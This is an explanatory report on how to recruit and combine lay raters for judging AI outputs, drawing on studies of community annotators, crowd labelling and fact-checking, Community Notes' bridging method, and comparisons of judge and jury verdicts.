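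Members of a group often disagree, sometimes so much that it is unclear what recruiting them achieves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves with affection or pride. For each of three slurs, six to nine members of the relevant community rated 100 social media posts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that works for more than two raters, was only 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs. The raters came from professional networks in AI, so they probably differed less in education than their communities as a whole.

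This is a serious objection to assuming that membership makes any one person's label correct, but a much weaker one to asking members at all. As with the joke that offended 30 raters in 100, the disagreement is itself a finding, and using outsiders who happened to agree would hide it. Some of the disagreement may also have been avoidable, because the raters had no training and often couldn't tell who had written a post or for whom. Whether they chose to report a post did depend on whether the slur was derogatory and whom it targeted, but they disagreed about those points too.

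If members disagree this much, one of them can't speak for the rest. In *DisaBench*, two raters judged each of 525 AI responses, and a fifth rater settled the 143 cases where they disagreed. That person labelled 57 of these responses harmful, nearly half of the 124 that ended up with the label. A different fifth rater might have produced quite different results.

One person can still point out a problem that nobody else has noticed. A wheelchair user might report that a chatbot's travel advice keeps telling her to ask strangers to lift her, and the developer can investigate this without a survey. It needs to ask more wheelchair users only if it wants to claim that they generally object, or to estimate how many do.

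The burden on raters is a harder problem. The people best placed to judge abuse are its targets, and rating it means reading more of it. Chance and colleagues paid $45 for the task and let people withdraw at any time, and only 21 of the 54 people who signed up finished. Some of the others may just have been busy, but at that rate a developer that wants 15 raters should expect to sign up about 39.

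Using AI models as raters would spare people this work, but models have biases of their own. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models rated the same content as angrier, more toxic and less professional when it was in African American English. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models also called comments hateful more readily when the comments targeted some groups than others. It is better to pay affected people well, let them skip items, and use their time only where it makes a difference. For example, raters don't need to be Muslim to recognise a threat to burn down a mosque.

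### Whom to recruit, and how many

1. **Decide whether the answer depends on who is reading.** If it doesn't, as with a drug dose, the developer should recruit for knowledge. It should require shared experience when it wants to know how a group takes an expression, or when raters need the group's dialect or daily life to work out what a text means. If the question is whether beginners can use an answer, raters need to be beginners, and the developer should screen out nurses from a test of medical advice for the public.
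2. **Recruit for the particular experience.** "Disabled" is too broad for a chatbot that gives advice on hearing aids, because a wheelchair user with good hearing is an outsider there. Place and language can matter as well. For *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), researchers recruited people with disabilities in both the United States and India, and had only those in India rate the posts in Hindi.
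3. **Look in more than one place.** Members of a single campaign group or professional network may share opinions that the wider group doesn't.
4. **Run a pilot.** About 15 members of the group and 15 outsiders can rate the same 100 items, with enough context to know who is speaking to whom. If outsiders predict the group's ratings well on some kinds of item, they can do the rest of those, and the developer can save the group's time for the others.

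The figure of 15 is based on the chance that a small panel will miss a minority view. If a share *q* of the group holds the view, the chance that *n* randomly chosen members include nobody who holds it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A single dissenting rating might be a mistake, so the last column of the table requires two.

| Share of the group with the minority view | Chance that 3 raters include none of them | Raters needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Raters needed for a 95% chance of at least two |
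|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 | 8 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 | 14 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 | 46 |

Three raters per group, as in *ModelCitizens*, will therefore often agree about a post that divides the group. Fifteen raters, the number Chance and colleagues had hoped to recruit for each word, will usually reveal a minority of 30%. These figures apply to one item. A smaller panel that rates 100 items can still show that a group is divided in general, as Chance and colleagues' panel did, but it can't reliably show which items divide the group.

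Finding out that people disagree takes far fewer raters than measuring how many do. If 30% of a group object to a phrase, the estimate from a panel of 15 could easily fall anywhere between 7% and 53%. Getting within about 10 percentage points takes 80 to 100 people, and the developer needs that many again for each subgroup it wants to report separately, such as older and younger members.

The same arithmetic applies to watching users. If one patient in five would pick the cold remedy that contains ibuprofen, a test with three patients will catch the problem about half the time, and a test with 14 will catch it 95% of the time.

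## Combining lay ratings, and when more raters do not help

Adding patients made the cold-remedy test more reliable because one patient picking the wrong box was enough to reveal the problem. But a developer who needs one verdict from many ratings has to combine them, and extra raters may then add nothing or even make the verdict worse.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. His theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent. If so, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

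Suppose raters decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and each is right 60% of the time. With three raters, the chance that all are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%, for a total of 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

Adding two raters to a panel of three changes the majority verdict only if the first three split two to one and both new raters vote with the minority. Suppose each rater is independently right 60% of the time. The first three are wrong by two to one 28.8% of the time, and both new raters are right 36% of the time, so the new raters correct a wrong verdict in 10.4% of cases. They overturn a correct verdict in 6.9% of cases (43.2% × 16%). Accuracy therefore rises by 3.5 percentage points, from 64.8% to 68.3%.

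The same thing happens whenever an odd-sized group grows by two. If *p* is the chance that one rater is right, the two new raters are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. This ratio is 1.5 when *p* is 60% and 0.67 when *p* is 40%, so at 40% every new pair makes the majority less accurate.

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
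|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Real raters are rarely independent, even if they vote in secret and have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who see the same evidence, or who learned to think about a subject in the same way, tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are straightforward, and each rater judges 70% of those correctly. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because a fluent explanation hides an error, and each rater judges only 20% of those correctly. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 25 is now right about 79% of the time instead of 85%, and adding more raters will never raise that above 80%. Adding raters lowers accuracy on the misleading answers, from 20% with a single rater to almost zero with a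 majority of 25, because the few who notice the error are outvoted.

### Averages of numerical ratings

For ratings on a numerical scale, the usual measure of accuracy is the expected squared error. Suppose each rater's error has two parts, a bias *b* that all the raters share and a personal part that varies with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. Averaging *n* ratings leaves the shared bias as it was. To find the variance of the average of the personal parts, we add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, and divide by *n*². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

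$$b^2 + \sigma^2 \times \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

As *n* grows, this falls towards *b*² + ρσ² but never below it. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* fits a curve of the same shape to the error in people's estimates in two experiments.

Suppose lay raters score how harmful an answer is from 0 to 100, with a spread of 20 and a shared bias of 2. One expert has a spread of 8 and no bias, so her expected squared error is 64.

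| Number of lay raters | Independent errors, bias of 2 | Correlation of 0.2, bias of 2 | Independent errors, bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 404 | 500 |
| 7 | 61 | 130 | 157 |
| 25 | 20 | 97 | 116 |
| 100 | 8 | 87 | 104 |
| No limit | 4 | 84 | 100 |

Seven independent lay raters beat the expert, but six fall just short, at 71. If the raters' personal errors have a correlation of 0.2, no number of them beats the expert, because even a million would reduce those errors no more than five independent raters would. No number is enough if their shared bias is 10, either.

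The developer can correct for a constant bias, but correlated errors may make ratings too high on one answer and too low on the next, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. The developer needs raters who make mistakes for different reasons, or someone who knows more.

### Cheap labels for language research

The best-known early test of crowds as labellers came from research on language software. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to do jobs that researchers usually gave to trained labellers. In one job, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for anger, fear and four other emotions. They also gave each headline a separate score for how positive or negative it was. Six experts had already scored the same headlines.

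On average, four workers' combined scores agreed with the experts as well as one expert agreed with the other five. Matching an expert took two workers for anger, disgust and sadness, and nine for surprise. For fear, the emotion on which the experts agreed most, ten workers still did slightly worse than an expert. The 7,000 scores cost two dollars in total.

Four workers therefore equalled one expert at predicting what other experts would say, but experts can be wrong. In another task, workers had to say which kind of president a passage was about, and their majority differed from the official label on only one of 177 passages. That label was an expert's mistake. It classified an Egyptian president who was planning a visit to Libya as the president of a company.

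Language models have since taken over much of this simple labelling. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at tasks such as sorting tweets and news articles by topic, and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. In the same year Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers on a summarising task were using a language model. That undermines the case for hiring a crowd, because workers who paste the same text into the same chatbot do not give independent ratings.

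### Crowds as fact-checkers

Social media companies, like AI developers, have far more material than experts can check. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The researchers also had 1,128 American online workers each rate 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, which took about 36 seconds per article. They averaged the ratings within politically balanced groups.

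The three fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. When workers could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight workers correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average of 22 workers correlated at 0.66. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them and so easier to predict. If the three fact-checkers' ratings varied about equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies about 0.57 with a typical fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers.

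The crowd did best where the answer was clearest. When the researchers turned the ratings of 26 workers into verdicts of "true" or "not true", about 83% were correct on articles that had divided none of the fact-checkers, and 74% on the rest. (Here "correct" means that they matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict.)

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a result less favourable to crowds. Each day, the researchers chose the most popular new articles from low-quality sources and had fact-checkers and about 90 Americans judge them within 72 hours of publication, according to a summary by two of the team (*A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press, 2021). A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. When the researchers combined lay answers by simple rules, crowds stayed below 63%, or reached 64% if they contained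 only people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods for combining answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which could explain their different results. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream publishers, and many of their articles were months or years old, so the facts had had time to come out. Their workers saw only the headline and opening, while Godel and colleagues' participants received the whole article. The less favourable experiment, by Godel and colleagues, is probably the better guide for an AI developer, because raters usually see new answers that nobody has checked.

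Political balance helped Allen and colleagues' crowds because the United States has about as many Democrats as Republicans, and their biases partly cancel. Balance doesn't remove errors that both sides share. The researchers also warn that where one group greatly outnumbers another, an ordinary average could let the majority endorse falsehoods about the minority.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

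Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), changed how it counts ratings to deal with lopsided crowds. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that a note originally counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters marked it so. But volunteers tended to approve notes by people on their own side and reject the rest, so a large enough side could get its notes approved without the other side's support.

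In February 2022 the company switched to a method called bridging, which favours notes that people approve of even though they usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* with a formula that *Two Fault Lines* (2026) sets out:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a baseline and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user generally is. The user's position on a scale is *f*ᵤ, and *f*ₙ measures how far the note appeals to one end of that scale. The software estimates these numbers from past ratings, without asking users about their politics, so people who often disagree end up far apart on the scale. The note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it is *i*ₙ, which must be at least 0.40 for the note to count as helpful.

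Suppose 90 raters sit at −1 on the scale and 10 at +1, all equally generous, with a baseline of 0.3. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The large camp all rate note A helpful, and the small camp all rate it not helpful. Note B is rated helpful by 80% of each camp. Under the old rule, A passes with 90% and B fails with 80%. Under bridging, the formula fits A's ratings with *f*ₙ = −0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. Both camps rate B the same, so its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which means B passes and A fails.

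It is less clear whether the switch produced better notes. Bertani and colleagues had ten independent evaluators judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Volunteers' ratings of one another's notes also divided less cleanly into two opposing camps after the switch, although the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Other things changed on the platform over the same months, so the new method may not have caused these differences.

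Requiring agreement between raters with opposing views leaves most notes without a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a consensus on only 11.5% of notes. Some of the others had too few ratings. Research that Bertani and colleagues cite found that published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, but a post typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

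Some of the missing notes are correct. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the method can suppress a fact-check on a divisive political claim even when the evidence is clear. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election were never shown to users.

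A small number of very active raters also have a lot of influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active were also the most partisan. When the researchers reran X's published software without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, were no longer shown. That is a lot of influence for ten people, though it hardly shows that the whole system is unstable. A developer that pays its raters can avoid this by assigning the items and limiting how many each person rates.

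Bridging is useful when a developer wants an answer that opposed groups can accept, such as how a chatbot should describe the arguments over abortion. It is a poor way to decide whether a dose is safe. If one camp distrusts a vaccine, a correct answer about it may never win approval from both sides. A mistake that both sides make will also pass easily.

### Choosing a few proven raters

The first few raters remove most of the noise that averaging can remove. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Professor Jack Soll describes asking his class how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. A single guess missed by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Soll says that going from one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50.

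A developer that knows which raters have been accurate can drop most of the other raters and lose little accuracy. Soll and two colleagues tested this on forecasts that professional economists had given the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1968. Averaging everyone's forecasts was more accurate than picking an economist at random. Averaging only the ten economists who had done best over the previous five quarters was more accurate still, and including more economists made the average worse.

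The error formula shows why averaging only the best raters can be more accurate than averaging everyone, and why it sometimes isn't. Suppose 5 of a developer's 50 raters have errors with a standard deviation of 10 and no bias, while the other 45 have a standard deviation of 30 and score 6 points too high on average. Apart from that bias, all the errors are independent. The average of all 50 has an expected squared error of about 46, of which 29 comes from the bias. The average of the five good raters has an expected squared error of 100/5 = 20. If the other 45 had no bias, the average of all 50 would have an error of about 16, so dropping them would make the result worse, even though each is a much worse judge.

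Allen and colleagues' fact-checking crowds were closer to that last case. Workers who knew more about politics, or who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning, agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only workers from the top half on either measure didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of workers needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, so selection still saved money.

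Selecting the best raters also requires a test that can separate skill from luck. Suppose all 50 raters are equally skilled and right 70% of the time, and the developer gives them 20 test items. The top five will probably score in the high 80s by luck alone, then average about 70% on the next batch, so the developer will have gained nothing by dropping the other 45. Using more test items reduces this risk, as does retesting the top scorers on new items.

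Instead of dropping anyone, the developer can give better raters more weight. On a question with two answers, if raters' errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate on both answers, the best weight for a rater who is right a share *a* of the time is

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters but not six. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the opposite answer. Snow and colleagues used a slightly more detailed version and estimated the weights from items that experts had labelled. It raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events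 came first.

### When raters can see one another's answers

Many websites show the average rating before asking for a new one. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested how this affects accuracy. About 1,700 people answered up to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from dog breeds to national populations. Some answered alone, while others saw the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the people who had said they were most confident.

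Without any of this information, the crowd's answer to a typical question beat about 60% to 66% of individuals. Over a set of 20 questions on one subject, it beat about 86% of them, because even people who did well on some questions did badly on others. On subjects where some people really knew more, such as the populations of countries, the best individuals still beat the crowd.

Showing people the crowd's answer so far lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd beat fewer individuals, but its average error fell slightly, from 22% of the true value to 19%. Showing people recent or confident answers made no clear difference.

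The harm came mostly from bad starts. The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers, so luck determined whether the crowd started well or badly. After a bad start, people who could see only the crowd's current answer tended to stay close to it, and the crowd didn't recover, whereas crowds in the other two groups did.

Someone outside the group can also skew its ratings from the start. In 2013 Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than comments left alone.

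Showing raters earlier ratings raises the correlation between their errors. If everyone copies the first rater, the correlation is 1 and the average of a hundred ratings is no more accurate than a single rating. The developer may not notice, because close agreement looks like a sign of quality. A high kappa among raters who could see one another's scores is therefore very weak evidence that they are right.

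An easy remedy is to have raters submit their own scores before they see anyone else's. The developer can keep those first scores even if it later lets raters revise them. It can then compare the two sets on items with known answers to see whether the revisions helped. Revising may well help when raters can exchange reasons as well as scores, as jurors do.

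## What juries show about lay groups that hear evidence and deliberate

Jurors are lay people who hear witnesses for both sides, receive instructions on the law from a judge, and discuss the case before giving a single verdict, so Condorcet's theorem about independent voters doesn't describe them. They don't explain their verdicts, and researchers can rarely listen to their deliberations. In the 1950s a team at the University of Chicago taped several civil juries. As Diamond (2006) recounts in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, one tape was played at a conference of judges, and the uproar led to a law against recording federal juries. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on judges, who also sit through the whole trial.

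### Judges and juries in the same trials

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led the Chicago team, used a questionnaire to ask judges how juries had decided trials in their courts and how they themselves would have decided the same trials without a jury. Some 555 judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials, and the results appeared in *The American Jury* (1966).

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of Kalven and Zeisel's study with 318 trials for serious crimes, held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The researchers asked judges to record their own verdicts while the jury was still out, so that its decision couldn't influence them. Judges and jurors also rated how strongly the evidence favoured conviction, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' opinions. Both teams counted half of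 the hung juries, which couldn't reach a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals.

| | Trials in the 1950s | Trials in 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In Phoenix, however, juries were slightly harsher than judges, though that could be chance. Agreement was close to 90% in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only about 65% in the Bronx and Washington. Prosecutors and defendants settle many cases before trial, so the differences between the four courts may come from the kinds of cases that reached their juries.

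Most of the disagreement came from trials with middling evidence. Judges rated the evidence 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale in 149 trials. They would have convicted in 116 of these, while juries convicted in 91. Juries acquitted in 35 trials where the judge would have convicted, and convicted in 10 where the judge would have acquitted. The result was almost the same when Eisenberg and colleagues used jurors' ratings of the evidence instead.

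### From agreement to accuracy

Much of the 75% agreement could arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) leaves out hung juries, which raises agreement in the later trials to 77%, but chance alone would produce 62%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.38 for those trials, compared with 0.47 for Kalven and Zeisel's.

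Even high agreement wouldn't prove that juries are accurate. Suppose judge and jury agree in 75 trials out of 100. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the chance *p* that each is right must satisfy

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75$$

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. The solution is about 85%, if we assume that each is right more often than not. But the same 75 agreements are compatible with very different levels of accuracy:

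| | Both right | Both wrong | Only judge right | Only jury right | Judge's accuracy | Jury's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 73 | 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Judge always right | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Jury always right | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75% | 100% |
| Same evidence often misleads both | 55 | 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

If the judge makes no more mistakes than the jury, their disagreements do limit how often the jury can be right. Whenever they disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree in 23 trials out of 100, they make at least 23 mistakes between them. The jury makes at least half of the mistakes, which is at least 11.5, so it is right at most 88.5% of the time.

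Spencer's estimate is slightly lower because he starts from independent errors, which means that both will occasionally be wrong together. If *A* is the rate of agreement, his formula for the jury's accuracy is

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

This gives 87% for the later trials and 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's. Spencer regards these figures as optimistic. Judge and jury can be misled by the same lying witnesses, so their errors probably coincide more often than by chance, which would make true accuracy lower. The estimate for juries also falls if judges are more accurate, for example to 82% in the later trials if the gap is 10 percentage points. The figures are therefore upper limits on jury accuracy unless juries are more accurate than judges, in which case they are upper limits on the judges' accuracy.

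Spencer also tried to estimate how often judges and juries convict the innocent and acquit the guilty. He treated each defendant's guilt as unobserved and looked for the error rates that best explained the pattern of verdicts and ratings of the evidence. In his preferred model, 28% of the defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted 86% of the guilty defendants and acquitted 75% of those who were not guilty. For judges, the figures were 98% and 63%. With guilt as the condition to detect, judges had higher sensitivity and juries had higher specificity.

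So out of 100 defendants, juries would convict about 7 innocent people and acquit 10 guilty ones, while judges would convict about 10 innocent people and acquit 1 guilty one. Judges make fewer mistakes overall, but juries spare about three more innocent people while acquitting about nine more guilty ones. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would therefore prefer juries. William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, put the ratio at ten to one.

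The estimated difference in wrongful convictions could easily be due to chance, and the trials weren't a representative sample. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently once the defendant's actual guilt or innocence and the rated strength of the evidence are taken into account. Convincing but false evidence would violate that assumption because it could mislead both.

### Why juries acquit more often

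Jurors might acquit more because they understand less, because they need more proof before they convict, or because they care about things the law tells them to ignore. Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54% of the disagreements to differences over the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. They thought jurors were "liberated" to follow their feelings when the evidence was close. But they had only the judges' explanations of what jurors were thinking, and judges sometimes misread juries: in the later trials, when judges predicted an acquittal, they were right only 69% of the time.

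Poor understanding is the explanation with the least support. If jurors acquitted because the case confused them, they should disagree with judges more often in complicated cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judge and jury agreed in 76% of trials where the judge rated the evidence simple and 81% where the judge rated it moderately complex. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials rated highly complex, but that is too few cases to tell us much. Juries with more education also tended to be less willing to convict, although the effect was weak and didn't appear in every city. Comparing judges' and juries' verdicts can't detect cases in which the same difficult evidence misleads both.

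The idea that juries have a higher threshold for conviction than judges fits the cases with middling evidence well. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of the scale, they would have convicted 65% of the time, against about 50% for juries. But in a 1971 experiment that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, judges said on average that proof beyond reasonable doubt required an 89% probability of guilt, while jurors said 79%. If both groups acted on those numbers, jurors would convict more readily than judges.

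Judges and juries also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Spencer found that their ratings fell into the same broad category (weak, medium or strong) only 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. In 15 trials, the jury acquitted although the judge thought the evidence was strong and would have convicted. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in only two trials where the jurors themselves thought the evidence was strong. Some acquittals that look lenient to a judge may therefore come from a different view of the witnesses. However, jurors rated the evidence after the verdict, so some may have marked it as weak to match their decision.

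Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, used 289 of the same trials to test whether feelings explain why judges and juries disagreed. Jurors had rated how fair they thought the law was, how sorry they felt for the defendant and how much they worried about what a conviction would do to him. In cases the jurors considered close, none of these ratings predicted acquittals where the judge would have convicted. In cases the judge considered close, such acquittals were more likely when jurors thought the law unfair, which gives Kalven and Zeisel some support. Sympathy tended to be lower when the jury acquitted.

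That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because jurors have little reason to feel sorry for someone they have just freed. A question asked after the verdict may therefore miss sympathy that influenced it. Farrell and Givelber acknowledge that jurors may not recognise their own motives. The best predictor of disagreement was whether the defendant had a criminal record. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record, compared with about 14% of the other trials. Farrell and Givelber count a clean record as evidence, but it could also make jurors like the defendant more.

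The way juries reach verdicts may contribute too. In 1988 Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reported that mock juries (volunteers who decide a simulated case) tended to move towards acquittal when they started evenly divided. Arguing for a reasonable doubt is easier than removing every other juror's doubts. A jury could therefore be more lenient than a judge even if each juror, deciding alone, would have required as much proof as the judge to convict.

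### How judges handle bias and reasoning problems

In real trials nobody knows the right answer, so comparing verdicts shows that judges and juries differ but not which is better. MacCoun (2005) points out in *Comparing Legal Factfinders* that experiments can avoid this problem by using tasks for which logic or the law supplies a standard. For example, they can test whether people ignore evidence they aren't supposed to use.

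American courts generally assume that judges can disregard unfairly prejudicial evidence. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) describes a boating accident lawsuit in which a judge sat without a jury. The judge excluded evidence that a defendant had been drinking, because it might be unfairly prejudicial. An appeals court threw out the judgment, reasoning that a judge can hear such evidence and disregard any improper conclusions.

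Experiments give little support for that much confidence. In 1994 Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave judges and jurors a product liability case, with or without prejudicial information. The information influenced both groups, even when they were told it was inadmissible. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that judges had trouble ignoring a settlement offer, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history. But the judges were able to disregard a confession that police had obtained after denying the suspect a lawyer. Perhaps the rule against using such confessions is so familiar that judges apply it almost automatically.

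Judges also make common reasoning errors. In a 2001 experiment by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, federal magistrate judges decided how much to award a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a hopeless request to dismiss the case because his damages were supposedly below $75,000, the minimum for that court. This irrelevant figure lowered their awards, which averaged about $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from the other judges.

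Another problem concerned a barrel that fell from a warehouse and hit a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly one time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of falling, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be carelessly secured and 90 of those would fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 would fall too. The chance that the fallen barrel was carelessly secured is therefore 90/1,089, or about 8%, though many people conclude that carelessness is almost certain. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range from four options, and about as many chose the highest range. In a 1978 test of the same kind of reasoning, 18% of doctors and medical students got the right answer, though they had no list of ranges to choose from.

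Steiner-Dillon concludes that judges have some advantages over lay people, but that most are small. Dan Kahan and colleagues found a larger advantage in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), an experiment in which they asked 253 judges and 800 members of the public to interpret ambiguous laws. One question was whether people who left water containers in a desert for later use had broken a law against littering. In one version they were helping migrants who had crossed the border illegally, and in another they were building a border fence. Members of the public tended to interpret the law to match their political and cultural values. The judges didn't, even though, on issues such as climate change and marijuana, their values divided them just as the public's did.

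Lawyers also resisted the bias, but law students were only slightly better than the public. Professional experience may therefore matter more than an aptitude for law, although the experiment didn't follow the same people through their careers. The resistance also seems limited to legal questions. A developer might reasonably prefer an experienced lawyer to an ordinary rater for applying a written policy evenly to left-wing and right-wing speech, but the result is no reason to trust that lawyer's opinion on climate policy.

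### Scientific and statistical evidence

Jurors often have to judge studies in fields they know nothing about. In *Juries Judging Science* (2025), Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, a set of people who don't receive the treatment under study. A lawyer can't assume that the other 40% will notice when a study has no control group.

In 2009, Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez tested whether 248 people eligible for jury service could spot flaws in an expert's research. Participants read about a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own experiment on witnesses' memory. Some read about a sound experiment. Others read a version with no control group, a version that mixed up two possible causes, or a version in which the researchers' expectations could have influenced the results. Participants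 rated the flawed experiment lower than the sound one only when the control group was missing. None of the flaws changed how believable they found the child.

Calling another expert to explain what is wrong can make jurors suspicious of good research too. Hans describes a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera in which mock jurors could tell strong expert evidence from weak. Hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of the original expert, even when his evidence was good, and didn't make them better at telling the difference. Rebuttals may work better when they are specific. In a 2021 experiment on fingerprints, a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's evidence by saying that the print in the case was too poor to judge or that it ruled out the defendant. An expert who discussed the method's general error rates had less effect.

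Numbers cause other problems. Suppose DNA from a crime scene would match 1% of people, and it matches the defendant. Many people conclude that there is a 99% chance he is guilty, which is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. But if 10,000 people could have committed the crime, about 100 innocent people would match as well, so on the DNA alone his chance of being guilty is only about 1%. The defence might argue that a match shared with 100 other people is worthless, which is also wrong. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 11 equally likely suspects, the match would raise the defendant's chance of guilt from 9% to about 91%. (This assumes that the laboratory made no mistake and that the real culprit would certainly match.)

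The way experts present numbers also matters. People find a match more impressive when an expert gives the chance of a coincidence as 0.001 than when the expert says 1 in 1,000. People who are less comfortable with numbers are less likely to recognise that 10% and 10 out of 100 are the same. Hans and two colleagues recommend that experts use tables and other visual aids to prevent such mistakes.

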